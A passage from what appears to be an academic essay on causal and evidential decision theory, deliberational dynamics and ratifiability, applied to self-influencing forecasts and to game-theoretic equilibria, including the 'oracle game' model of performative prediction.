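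A deliberational equilibrium is a state that another round of deliberation leaves unchanged. For every rule that seeks the good, the equilibria are the states in which no act is better than the status quo. In such a state, every act the agent gives some credence must be equally good, because if one were worse than the average, another would be better.

### Pressing the Psychopath Button

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, arrives at the same procedure from a principle that he names after Edith Piaf: anyone who can predict that she will later regret a choice is not choosing rationally. He compares an agent's later self to a friend who shares her values and initial beliefs but has learned something more. She should follow the friend's advice even if he couldn't tell her what he had learned, so she should also defer to what she expects to prefer once she knows more.

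A causal decision theorist can satisfy this principle in Newcomb's problem, since she prefers both boxes before and after learning what they contain. She cannot always satisfy it in Egan's Psychopath Button, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but believes that only a psychopath would press it. In Arntzenius's version, pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while refraining is worth 0 either way. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, rising to 0.9 conditional on pressing and falling to 0 conditional on refraining.

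Plain CDT uses Paul's initial credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath. Pressing then has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, so Paul should press. But once he is sure that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9 and the expected value of pressing falls to −89. (Arntzenius gives −80, which is an arithmetic error.) He now prefers to refrain. If he becomes sure that he will refrain, he is also sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10.

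Deliberation stops between these extremes. If Paul's credence that he will press is x, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9x, and pressing is worth 10 − 99x. Pressing and refraining have equal value when x is 10/99, or about 10.1%, and his credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11. Arntzenius gives 1/11 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but at those credences pressing would still be worth 1 more than refraining, so deliberation would continue.

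Paul's initial credences imply that he is about 1.1% confident that he will press. With k = 100 in the Nash rule, successive rounds raise this to 9.1%, 9.9% and 10.06%. With k = 1, he is less cautious. The first round takes him to 90%, the second returns him to about 1%, and he swings between roughly those figures forever, never reaching equilibrium, although one exists in both cases. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), an online simulator of the procedure, suggests increasing k if a run fails to settle.

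### What the agent may do at equilibrium

Arntzenius tentatively holds that a man who is 10% confident that he will press has made a decision. He takes a mixed decision to be the set of credences an agent has in her acts at the end of rational deliberation, and has decision theory evaluate those credences instead of the acts. He admits that this is odd. On the more natural account, Paul would delegate the choice to a random device set to press with probability 10/99. Arntzenius objects that people rarely have such a device, and that anyone who did would face a different problem, with infinitely many extra options.

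In papers published in 2012 and 2018, James Joyce argues that an agent should act on CDT's recommendation only after taking account of all the relevant evidence freely available to her, including evidence about what she is likely to do. In the Button case, this brings Paul to the equilibrium, where pressing and refraining are equally good, so Joyce allows him to pick either. If Paul picks pressing, he will then have stronger evidence that he is a psychopath and will wish he had refrained. Joyce holds that this regret does not show that Paul chose irrationally, because he could not have had that evidence before he chose.

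Plain CDT's advice to press looked reckless because it relied on Paul's complacent estimate of a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. Joyce's view still permits him to press, but he now puts that chance at 1 in 11, and at those odds a loss of 100 exactly balances a gain of 10.

*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) argues that the proposal made by Arntzenius and by David Wallace relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. The method of calculation matters for the Button. At equilibrium, pressing and refraining both have a causal value of 0, so their average is 0. But suppose that many people like Paul reach this state and 10/99 of them press. Nine in ten of those who press are psychopaths, so the group's average outcome is about −9, while people who firmly refrain get 0. A causal decision theorist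 can answer that the −9 reflects what sort of people press the button rather than what pressing does to them.

### From 0.3 to 0.1

In the foreseen bank run, deliberation changes only how likely the forecaster thinks she is to print each figure. If she is certain that she will print 0.3, she puts the chance of a run at 0.246. Her expected Brier loss rises with the square of the distance between her report and that chance, so every report between 0.192 and 0.3 has a lower expected loss than 0.3. Any rule that seeks the good will therefore move some of her credence to reports in this range.

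The simplest rule moves all of it to the best report at once. The figures below, calculated from the map, show the report she expects to print after each round.

| Round | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.803 |

The first sequence approaches 0.1 and the second approaches 0.9. A newspaper that repeatedly printed the last observed chance would produce the same numbers, and retraining a machine-learning model on data it has influenced is a similar process. The forecaster, however, goes through these steps in her head before she prints a figure. The analysts have already predicted that figure, and she is working out what they must have predicted.

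She can stop deliberating only when she is certain that she will print a particular fixed point. Whatever her credences about what she will print, her single best report is r, her overall estimate of the chance of a run. If she gave any credence to printing another figure, r would be better than her average across the possible reports, and she would have to keep deliberating. The equilibria are therefore certainty of printing 0.1, certainty of printing 0.6 and certainty of printing 0.9. These three figures are also the ratifiable reports. Since she ends up certain, Arntzenius's view and Joyce's lead to the same report.

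The report 0.6 is an equilibrium, and so performatively stable, but it is dynamically unstable because deliberation that starts nearby moves away from it. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by approximately the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small departures from those reports shrink. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so small departures grow by more than a fifth each round. A forecaster who expects to print exactly 0.6 will stay there, but any departure, however small, takes her to 0.1 or 0.9.

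An undecided forecaster can also reach 0.6 if her credences have exactly the right values. Suppose her credence is 3/8 that she will print 0.1 and 5/8 that she will print 0.9. Her estimate of the chance of a run is then 0.6, and if she moves all her credence to printing 0.6, she will stay there. Any small change in those two starting credences would lead her to 0.1 or 0.9 instead.

In the foreseen charity appeal, deliberation approaches 0.7 from any starting point, because the slope is 0.2 everywhere. A forecaster who starts at 0.3, for example, moves to 0.62, then 0.684, then about 0.697.

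### Arrogance

Greaves applies the deliberational approach to beliefs, so that a credence is acceptable only if it is in equilibrium. Her Arrogance and Promotion cases both have the map f(p) = 1 − p, but in Arrogance the credence is only evidence about the truth and does not affect it. The surer a man is that he is arrogant, the less likely he is to be arrogant, because arrogant people seldom think they are.

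If he expects to have a credence of 0.2, the chance that he is arrogant is 0.8, so CDT recommends a credence of 0.8. If he expects to have a credence of 0.8, the chance is 0.2, so CDT recommends 0.2. A deliberator who always jumps to the best response alternates between the two forever. The map from expected credence to recommended credence has a slope of −1, so each jump takes him to the other side of 0.5 but no closer to it.

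If he moves more slowly, going only a quarter of the way to the best response each time, his credence rises from 0.2 to 0.35, then to 0.425 and 0.4625, and converges on 0.5. At 0.5, the best response is the credence he already has. EDT also recommends 0.5, so in this case deliberation removes the disagreement between the theories.

To see in general when caution helps, suppose a deliberator moves a fraction ε of the way to the best response in each round. Near a fixed point, the distance is then multiplied by

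1 − ε(1 − f′),

where f′ is the slope there. If the slope is below 1, a small enough ε always makes the distance shrink. For the smoothed traffic map, whose slope is −3 at its fixed point, jumping all the way triples the distance, but any ε below one half leads to 0.5. If the slope is above 1, as it is at 0.6 on the bank map, the distance grows however small ε is. Moving gradually prevents a deliberator from overshooting, but it cannot make 0.6 attractive.

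Arntzenius guarantees that an equilibrium exists by assuming that the agent has finitely many acts and a continuous update rule, so that Brouwer's theorem applies. The original traffic map, which jumps from 0.8 to 0.2 at a report of 0.5, shows why the number of acts matters. When drivers act on a prediction of the service's report, there is no equilibrium if the service can print any probability, but there is one if it has to round to the nearest ten percentage points. Suppose the service has credence 5/12 that it will print 0.4, in which case the chance of a jam is 0.8, and credence 7/12 that it will print 0.5, in which case the chance is 0.2. Its overall estimate of the chance of a jam is then 0.45. Reports of 0.4 and 0.5 are equally close to this estimate, and no other permitted report is closer.

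Neither report is ratifiable, so the deliberational theory permits an answer that ratificationism does not. However, the forecaster's credences can be in equilibrium even if neither forecast is accurate. Here the true chance is 0.8 if the service prints 0.4 and 0.2 if it prints 0.5, so the answer is of little use to drivers.

### A published forecast needs only one comparison

When depositors respond to the printed figure itself, there is only one causal state, so the forecaster's credence that she will print a particular figure doesn't affect the expected loss of any report. The ranking of reports therefore stays the same throughout deliberation, with the performatively optimal report at the top. Deliberation can only make her more confident that she will print that report.

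Greaves's two cases with the map 1 − p illustrate the difference. In Promotion, Alice's credence affects her boss, so CDT recommends 0.5 immediately, whatever she expects to believe. In Arrogance, the man has to deliberate to reach 0.5.

Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, argues that Skyrms's model handles cases without feedback badly. He examines another of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin rule, which multiplies the credence in each act by the ratio of its value to the value of the status quo. In one game, a player learns after the first round that one act is worth 1 and the other 0.5, and later rounds tell her nothing new. Yet the rule raises her credence in the better act only gradually, from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and she is still not certain after eight rounds. Harper concludes that the rule needs a provision for stopping early. This is a fair criticism of the rule as a model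 of thought, but it does not affect the theory's recommendation, because she still ends up at the better act.

### Does the starting point deserve so much weight?

In the foreseen bank run, a forecaster who starts out expecting to report 0.5 ends up at 0.1, and one who starts at 0.7 ends up at 0.9. The bank's fate therefore depends on the forecaster's first guess about what she will report, which may seem strange.

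A defender of the theory can reply that the forecaster's first guess is evidence of what the analysts predicted. If she has good reason to expect that she will print a low figure, because she always has, she also has good reason to think the analysts predicted one. A calm forecast is then the best response to what they have probably done. This reply works well for a newspaper with a long record but has less force for a forecaster with no record on which to base her first guess.

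She might try to be neutral by spreading her credence evenly over all the reports from 0 to 1. The average of the bank map over that range is about 0.489. If she then moves all her credence to 0.489, deliberation will take her to 0.1. But if the middle fixed point were at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same even spread would give about 0.512, and deliberation would take her to 0.9.

Harper makes a similar complaint about games. In his example, the first player can take a safe payoff of 0.6 or choose between two risky moves, L and R. She receives 1 if she plays L and the second player gives the best reply to it. When both players start with equal credences in all their options, L and R look equally likely to the second player, so he has no reason to favour either of his replies. Both risky moves are then worth 0.5 to the first player, and the Darwin rule leads her to the safe payoff. Harper argues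 that rational players would reason their way to the outcome worth 1, so starting with equal credences needs its own justification. That justification would have to come from reasoning about the structure of the game, and deliberational theory was supposed to supply that reasoning.

The update rule can matter as much as the starting point. Suppose the bank forecaster gives equal credence to printing 0.1 and 0.9, so her estimate of the chance of a run is 0.5. Every report between 0.1 and 0.9 is better than her status quo. One rule might move all her credence to 0.5, then to 0.476 in the next round, and eventually to 0.1. Another might first move it all to 0.7 and eventually to 0.9. Both rules seek the good. Her evidence about the analysts is the same in each case, so the defence of starting points as evidence does not explain why she should use one rule rather than the other.

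Some rules cannot move a forecaster who is already certain what she will report. The Darwin rule multiplies each credence by a ratio, so a credence of zero stays at zero. A forecaster who was certain that she would print 0.3 would remain certain under this rule, even though 0.246 is better. The Nash rule would move her away from 0.3. Pacuit quotes an argument that an agent who is sure what she will do has no need to deliberate, but this forecaster's certainty keeps her at a report she can see is not the best.

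Arntzenius avoids both kinds of dependence by treating deliberation as a way to show that equilibria exist. He suggests that an ideally rational agent is always already in an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has higher utility. In the bank run, his proposal gives the same result as choosing the ratifiable report with the best expected score. Both exclude 0.6 and leave 0.1 and 0.9 tied.

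A causal decision theorist may hesitate over this addition. An agent who prefers one equilibrium for its higher utility is comparing what would probably be true in each, including what the analysts would have predicted, which she cannot influence. Causal theorists object when EDT compares acts this way. Arntzenius's reason for the addition is that it would be unfortunate for an ideally rational person to end up in a worse equilibrium than she needed to. This is close to the complaint that people who take both boxes end up poorer, which he dismisses when someone makes it against CDT.

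### Can a deliberator predict her own choice?

The procedure requires the agent to have credences about her own act while she is still deciding on it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she can have them in any sense that is useful for the decision. One argument is that bets can't measure these credences. Economists and philosophers often measure a person's credence in an event by the price she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose someone offers the forecaster a bet that pays $100 if she prints 0.1. If $100 matters more to her than her score, she can buy the bet at any price below $100 and then print 0.1. The price she accepts depends on what she is willing to do, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to print 0.1.

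Levi adds that an agent who is certain she will choose rationally, and who can predict which choice is rational, must give her other options a probability of zero. They are then no longer options for her, so she has nothing left to deliberate about.

Defenders of these credences reply that the betting argument shows only that bets are a poor way to measure them. A bet on one's own act changes the reasons for performing it, but the agent may already have had a credence, just as a liquid has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it. People also seem to predict their own acts while deliberating, as when a man on a diet is fairly sure that he will accept dessert but is still making up his mind. Levi's argument is stronger against an agent who is certain of her own rationality than against one who keeps some doubt, and a deliberator in Skyrms's model can keep some doubt until the end.

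Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, responds to Jeffrey's related worry that an agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see herself as choosing freely. He argues that an agent's beliefs about the acts immediately available to her are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation. On his view, deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

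This allows credences about one's own acts, but it complicates their use in the bank run. If the forecaster may believe what she likes about her own report, she may start near 0.1 or near 0.9, and no evidence obliges her to prefer one. The starting point was supposed to determine which report she settles on, but she is now free to choose the starting point.

If Spohn and Levi are right, plain CDT has the same problem as the deliberational version when the forecast is foreseen. To calculate r, the forecaster needs a credence in each figure that the analysts might have predicted. Because the analysts are accurate, she cannot have that credence without also having a credence that she will print that figure. She can still apply the ratifiability test, provided that she can suppose a decision without first giving it a probability. She would ask what the analysts would have predicted if she had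 decided on 0.1, and whether 0.1 would then be her best report. The issue does not arise in the published version.

### Credences that an ideal agent never has

Greaves raises a difficulty that is more serious for beliefs than for acts. CDT uses the agent's initial credences to evaluate adopting a credence, but a theory of ideal rationality is meant to determine which credences she should have. If she is always ideally rational, she never has initial credences that differ from those the theory recommends, so it is unclear what "initial" refers to.

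In Arrogance, the man who expects to have a credence of 0.2 that he is arrogant must already think, on reflection, that the chance he is arrogant is 0.8. He therefore starts with one opinion about his arrogance and confidently predicts that he will have another. If his real credence is 0.8, he has not yet adopted the one he predicted. If it is 0.2, the theory has been using a credence he does not have.

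One can answer by no longer modelling deliberation as a process, as Arntzenius does. The theory then requires only that a credence be best by the agent's own judgment once she has it. In Arrogance, only a credence of 0.5 meets this requirement, so her initial credence no longer matters. Nor does it matter which good-seeking rule she would have used, because all such rules have the same equilibria.

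The answer is less complete when several equilibria exist. Without a process, the agent has no starting point to select one, so she must accept any of them or add a rule such as Arntzenius's comparison of utilities. Unlike an ideal believer, the newspaper's forecaster has an actual initial forecast. She has a draft on Thursday morning, perhaps based on last week's figure, and revises it before Friday, so the equilibrium she reaches depends on that draft.

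## Checking which recommendations are Nash equilibria

When depositors act on a prediction of the forecast, ratificationism and deliberational decision theory both lead the bank forecaster to one of three accurate reports: 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Each report is part of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only her own choice. The forecaster has no obvious opponent, so this claim makes sense only once we describe the second player.

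### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues do so in what they call the oracle game. The name comes from oracle AI, a proposed kind of AI system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own. A forecaster chooses a report p, and at the same time a second player, here called the modeller, chooses a number q between 0 and 1. A strictly proper scoring rule S determines both payoffs:

- The forecaster receives S(p, q).
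- The modeller receives S(q, f(p)).

The forecaster does best by matching q, and the modeller does best by matching f(p).

In the foreseen bank run, q is the chance of a run once the analysts have told depositors what the paper will print. The modeller, which need not be a person, stands for whatever adjusts q to fit the predicted report. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an earlier version of the same analysis, gives the example of a forecasting system with two modules, one that makes predictions and one that updates the system's beliefs. It also allows the modeller's payoff to take other forms, as long as the payoff is highest when q equals f(p).

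Suppose the forecaster chooses 0.3 and the modeller 0.246. The modeller cannot gain by changing this, because f(0.3) = 0.246, but the forecaster would do better with 0.246. If she switches to 0.246, the modeller would do better with 0.195. If both choose 0.1, neither can gain by changing their choice alone.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the fixed points, the forecaster's equilibrium reports and the performatively stable reports are the same. A report is performatively stable if it scores best when the chance it produces is held fixed.

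1. Suppose p is a fixed point, so that f(p) = p. If we hold the chance at that value, p is the honest report, and under a strictly proper rule the honest report has the best expected score. So p is stable.
2. Suppose p is stable, and let the modeller choose q = f(p). Because p is stable, the forecaster cannot do better against q. The modeller is honestly reporting the chance f(p), so it cannot do better either. The two choices form a Nash equilibrium.
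3. Suppose p and q form a Nash equilibrium. The forecaster's only best reply to q is q itself, so p = q. The modeller's only best reply to p is f(p), so q = f(p). It follows that p = f(p), and p is a fixed point.

The proof requires the scoring rule to be strictly proper. If a rule pays one dollar for every report, the forecaster earns the same whether or not the report is honest, and every pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium.

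Randomizing adds no equilibria. If the modeller randomizes over values of q, the forecaster's only best reply is the average of those values, and the modeller then has only one best reply to that forecast. The original traffic map has no fixed point, so its oracle game has no Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed.

If the traffic service has to round its report to the nearest ten percentage points, the game gains an equilibrium. In it, the service randomizes between reporting 0.4 and 0.5, with the same probabilities at which deliberation settled, and the modeller chooses 0.45.

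### The belief that makes the game apply

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent in the oracle game who wants to maximize her score and believes that her report p influences the score causally, while f(p) influences it only acausally. If she uses CDT, her ratifiable reports are the Nash equilibria of the game, and deliberational decision theory also leads to them. Given the same beliefs, EDT recommends the performatively optimal report.

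Each part of the condition is necessary. The forecaster must think she can change how far her report is from the chance, since otherwise she has nothing to choose. She must also think she cannot change the chance itself. If donors read the charity's forecast before they give, their response is an effect of the report, so CDT recommends 0.767 instead of the equilibrium report of 0.7. If half the response comes from donors who read the forecast, the ratifiable report is 0.729, which is not an equilibrium of the oracle game either.

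The condition concerns what the forecaster believes, and she could be mistaken. Suppose donors read the charity's forecast, but she thinks they have already decided based on an accurate leak. Deliberation then leads her to forecast 0.7. She prints it, donors respond, and the chance of success is 0.7. A better-informed colleague who followed the same theory would print 0.767, and the chance would then be 0.713.

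### Moving first

The players in the oracle game choose simultaneously. If the modeller instead sees the forecaster's report p before choosing, the modeller will always choose f(p). The forecaster can anticipate this, so she picks the p that maximizes S(p, f(p)). This is the performatively optimal report and the Stackelberg solution of the game.

Moving first never hurts the forecaster, because she can always print an equilibrium report and receive her equilibrium payoff. It usually helps, though only a little in the charity appeal.

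The Stackelberg solution is a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which the modeller moves second and its strategy assigns a q to every report it might see. If the modeller answers each p with f(p), the forecaster's best reply is the performatively optimal report, and the modeller can't do better by changing its strategy. In the simultaneous game, the modeller chooses a single number, so the forecaster can change her report without changing q.

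The report is also inaccurate if the modeller moves first. The forecaster will copy whatever q she sees, so the modeller receives S(q, f(q)) and chooses the q that maximizes it. In the charity appeal, both players then choose 0.767, although the chance of success is 0.713. In a forecasting system with two modules, the belief module would be exploiting the prediction module.

When a forecast is published, the forecaster moves first, because donors or depositors respond to what she prints. When a forecast is foreseen, the analysts make their prediction before she prints anything, so she does not move first. Under EDT she still chooses as if she did, because she evaluates each report using the chance of the outcome given that report.

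| Theory | Published forecast | Foreseen forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.767 for the charity, 1 for the bank: not equilibria | 0.767 and 1: not equilibria |
| Plain CDT | 0.767 and 1: not equilibria | her own estimate of the chance: an equilibrium only in special cases |
| Ratificationism | 0.767 and 1: not equilibria | 0.7 for the charity; 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 for the bank: all equilibria |
| Deliberational decision theory | 0.767 and 1: not equilibria | 0.7 for the charity; 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 for the bank, depending on where deliberation starts: all equilibria |

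"Equilibrium" in the table means a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous oracle game. The optimal report can also happen to be an equilibrium, as in Greaves's Promotion case, where both are one half.

Plain CDT recommends an equilibrium report only in special cases, which depend on what the forecaster expects to print. If she is certain that she will print m, CDT recommends f(m). If she follows that recommendation and her expectation is correct, then m = f(m), so m is an equilibrium report. Without a correct expectation, she can print an equilibrium report only by luck. For example, a charity forecaster who gives equal credence to printing 0.6 and 0.8 estimates the chance of success at 0.7 and prints 0.7, which is the equilibrium report even though she gave no credence to printing it.

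### Ratifiable choices in games between people

The same connection holds when the other player is a person. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, considers games in normal form, in which each player chooses a strategy without being able to influence what the others choose. The rules therefore supply the causal assumption that CDT needs. A player can still regard her own choice as evidence of her opponent's. She calculates the value of b on the supposition of a as before, with his possible choices t as the causal states:

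U(b | a) = Σ Cr(t | a) · u(b, t),

where Cr(t | a) is her credence that he will choose t on the supposition that she chooses a, and u(b, t) is her payoff from the two choices together.

Suppose each of two players is certain that if she plays her strategy from a given pair, the other player will play the other strategy. Each strategy is then ratifiable exactly when it is a best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium if and only if both strategies are ratifiable.

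Harper derives these certainties from strategic reasoning, in which each player assumes that her opponent will find the best reply to whatever she does. He illustrates the result with the following game, where Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays bottom | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Column's best reply to top is left, and his best reply to bottom is right. Row expects him to play his best reply, so she expects 3 if she plays top and 2 if she plays bottom, and EDT recommends top. CDT recommends bottom, because it pays more than top whichever side Column chooses. Only bottom is ratifiable, because if Row had decided on top, Column would play left, and she could get 10 by switching to bottom. Bottom and right form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

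Here EDT recommends against the equilibrium act, even though Row has no special insight into Column and assumes only that he will reply well. Harper concludes that EDT gets the answer wrong. A defender of EDT might object that Row is certain she will get either 3 or 2, so she should take the 3. Harper answers that the game would reduce to a choice between 3 and 2 only if Row's choice fixed the objective chance of Column's choice, and the rules of the game exclude this.

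To work out what Column will do if she plays top, Row has to reason backwards from her choice to what he must have expected. To evaluate switching to bottom, she has to hold his choice fixed. A forecaster testing a report in the foreseen bank run combines the same two kinds of reasoning.

### Matching pennies

Some games have an equilibrium only if the players can randomize. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the sides match and loses a dollar to him if they differ. If Ann decides on heads and expects Bob to anticipate it, she should expect him to show tails, and she would then do better with tails herself. The same problem arises if she decides on tails, so neither choice is ratifiable.

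The game has the same structure as Death in Damascus, and again a coin toss is ratifiable if the opponent can foresee the toss but not how it will land. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss a coin. Harper thinks that needing mixed strategies is no more a defect in the ratifiability requirement than in the usual requirement that a game's solution be an equilibrium.

Allowing mixed strategies can also keep the requirement from leading to a foolish recommendation. Harper takes an example from Skyrms in which a very good predictor hides money under three shells, and the player keeps whatever is under the shell she picks.

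| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 10 cents | nothing | nothing |
| Shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

If the player decides on shell 2, she will wish she had picked shell 3, and vice versa. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable single choice, and it earns her ten cents. But suppose she picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and expects the predictor's guess to follow the same probabilities. Shells 2 and 3 are then each worth about $73 to her, and shell 1 is worth nothing, so the mixture is ratifiable.

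In a mixed equilibrium, a player has no positive reason to follow the mixture. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discusses these cases as neutral equilibria, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other but not the only one. If Bob decides between heads and tails with a fair coin toss, Ann does equally well by showing heads, showing tails or using any lottery between them. Gibbard finds it strange that the theory still singles out the fair toss for Ann.

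Harper's reasoning gives part of an answer by explaining why a fair coin toss is the only lottery that is stable as a plan. If Ann planned to show heads 60% of the time, she should expect Bob to have anticipated the plan and to show tails. She would then lose 20 cents on average by keeping to her plan, but break even on average by tossing a fair coin. The reasoning doesn't explain why she should show heads once her coin has landed heads. The oracle game avoids this difficulty when the forecaster may report any probability, because a strictly proper score gives her exactly one best reply.

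One can also read the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as beliefs. The even odds on Ann's choice then describe Bob's uncertainty about her, and she need not toss a coin. But an equilibrium then requires the players' beliefs to be consistent with each other, and rationality alone does not ensure that they are. Ann might show heads because she thinks Bob will show heads. She might think so because she believes that he expects tails from her, and that he expects tails because he thinks she expects tails from him. We can extend this chain forever without attributing a mistake in reasoning to either player.

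Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that common knowledge of the players' rationality implies correlated rationalizability, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They prove that correlated rationalizability is equivalent to a refined form of correlated equilibrium in which different players may hold different probabilities. They also prove a matching result for players who each believe that the others act independently. That belief matters only with three or more players, because only then can one player suspect that two others' choices are connected.

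### Correlated beliefs

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. In 1987 he argued that we should expect it from rational players who share the same initial probabilities, including probabilities for their own acts.

UPC's *Solution concepts* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the standard definition. Start with a probability distribution over the possible combinations of choices. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every choice s that she might make, s has at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative, given the other players' probabilities conditional on s. For two players who share the distribution, the condition on each player is

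Σ Cr(t | s) · u(s, t) ≥ Σ Cr(t | s) · u(s′, t)

for every alternative s′. This is the test for ratifiability, applied to every choice that has some probability of occurring. Players who share their probabilities and make only ratifiable choices are therefore in a correlated equilibrium, but they need not be in a Nash equilibrium. As UPC explains, a correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium when the distribution is a product, meaning that the players' choices are statistically independent.

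The game of chicken shows what correlation can add. Two drivers approach an intersection from different streets, and each can stop or go.

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Driver goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver stops with probability one half, independently of the other, and expects a payoff of 2.5. Suppose instead that a traffic signal selects one of three combinations with equal probability: both stop, only the first driver goes, or only the second goes. It shows each driver only her own instruction. A driver told to go knows the other has been told to stop, so she gets 5 by going and would get 4 by stopping. A driver told to stop thinks the other is equally likely to stop or go, so stopping and going are both worth 2.5 to her and she has no reason to disobey. Before the signal, each driver's expected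 payoff is 10/3, or about 3.3.

The players can do without a real signal if they share beliefs in which their choices are correlated, perhaps because they grew up with the same customs. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, reach Aumann's conclusion from a principle they call joint coherence. It extends to games the rule against accepting bets that guarantee someone else a profit. They weaken the assumption of shared initial probabilities and derive the weaker version as a theorem.

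In the foreseen bank run, a forecaster may think she is equally likely to print 0.1 or 0.9. Because the analysts are accurate, the chance of a run is 0.1 if she prints 0.1 and 0.9 if she prints 0.9. These beliefs form a correlated equilibrium of the oracle game, because conditional on either report, she has no reason to switch. They are not a Nash equilibrium, because the report and the chance are not independent. Under plain CDT, she should print 0.5.

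### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, uses these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a player faces a near-copy of herself and believes the copy will match her choice with probability x, whichever choice she makes. Conditional on cooperating, she expects a payoff of 2x. Conditional on defecting, she expects x + 3(1 − x), or 3 − 2x. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when x is above 3/4. When x is 0.99, the expected payoffs are 1.98 for cooperating and 1.02 for defecting.

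CDT recommends defecting at every x, because defecting adds 1 to the player's payoff whatever her copy does. For the same reason, defecting is the only ratifiable choice, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium. The case for CDT in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a decision should aim to bring about good outcomes, not signs of them. Cooperating would give the player evidence that her copy cooperates but would not cause it to cooperate.

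EDT recommends cooperating here because the players are similar. If the player instead expects a best reply, as in Harper's strategic reasoning, she expects her opponent to defect whatever she does. Her choice is then not evidence about his, so EDT also recommends defecting. The two theories agree about the prisoner's dilemma between strangers who reason strategically, but they disagree about Harper's other game, in which the best reply depends on what Row does.

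Some theorists take the case of the copy as a reason to revise the idea of equilibrium. Fourny objects to Nash equilibrium's assumption that the opponent's choice would stay the same if the player changed hers. He builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. Hofstadter argued that ideal reasoners in a symmetric game will all reach the same answer, so each should choose the strategy that works best if everyone adopts it. Fourny extends this to asymmetric games in which no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. His equilibrium does not always exist, but when it does, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

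In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn defends a related concept, the dependency equilibrium, in which, roughly, each player's act has the best expected payoff conditional on performing it. He holds that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even when the game is played only once. A correlated equilibrium uses Cr(t | s) to evaluate both s and the alternative s′, whereas a dependency equilibrium uses Cr(t | s′) to evaluate s′. So a player who considers defecting against her copy expects the copy to defect too.

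The foreseen charity appeal resembles this version of the prisoner's dilemma, because both players can do better away from the Nash equilibrium. At the equilibrium, the forecaster and the modeller both choose 0.7 and each has an expected Brier loss of 0.210. If the forecaster follows EDT and prints 0.767, and the modeller chooses the matching chance of 0.713, the forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.207 and the modeller's to about 0.204, because success has become easier to predict. But readers of the forecast, who have no payoff in the oracle game, get a figure that is too high.

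### Many forecasters

An outcome often depends on many forecasts at once, as when readers see a poll of experts or a prediction market price. Oesterheld and colleagues model this as a game. Each forecaster n submits a report pₙ and has a weight wₙ, her share of the market's capital, with the weights summing to 1. The published forecast is the weighted average of the reports, p̂, and the probability of the event is f(p̂). A strictly proper rule scores each forecaster on her own report, so she can gain by being accurate and by using her influence on the average to make the event more predictable.

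At a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, each forecaster's error is at most her weight times the bound that would apply if she were alone. For the Brier score and a smooth map, a report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

pₙ − f(p̂) = wₙ f′(p̂)(pₙ − ½).

If N forecasters for the charity appeal have equal weights, so that w = 1/N, they all submit the same report, and the equation gives

p = (0.56 − 0.1w)/(0.8 − 0.2w).

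The formula is the same as for a lone forecaster whose printed report produces a fraction w of the response, while the rest comes from people who foresaw the report. In both cases, the forecaster controls only that fraction and takes the rest as given. Some example values follow.

| Number of equal forecasters | Report of each | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.706 |
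| 10 | 0.705 | 0.701 |
| 100 | 0.7005 | 0.7001 |

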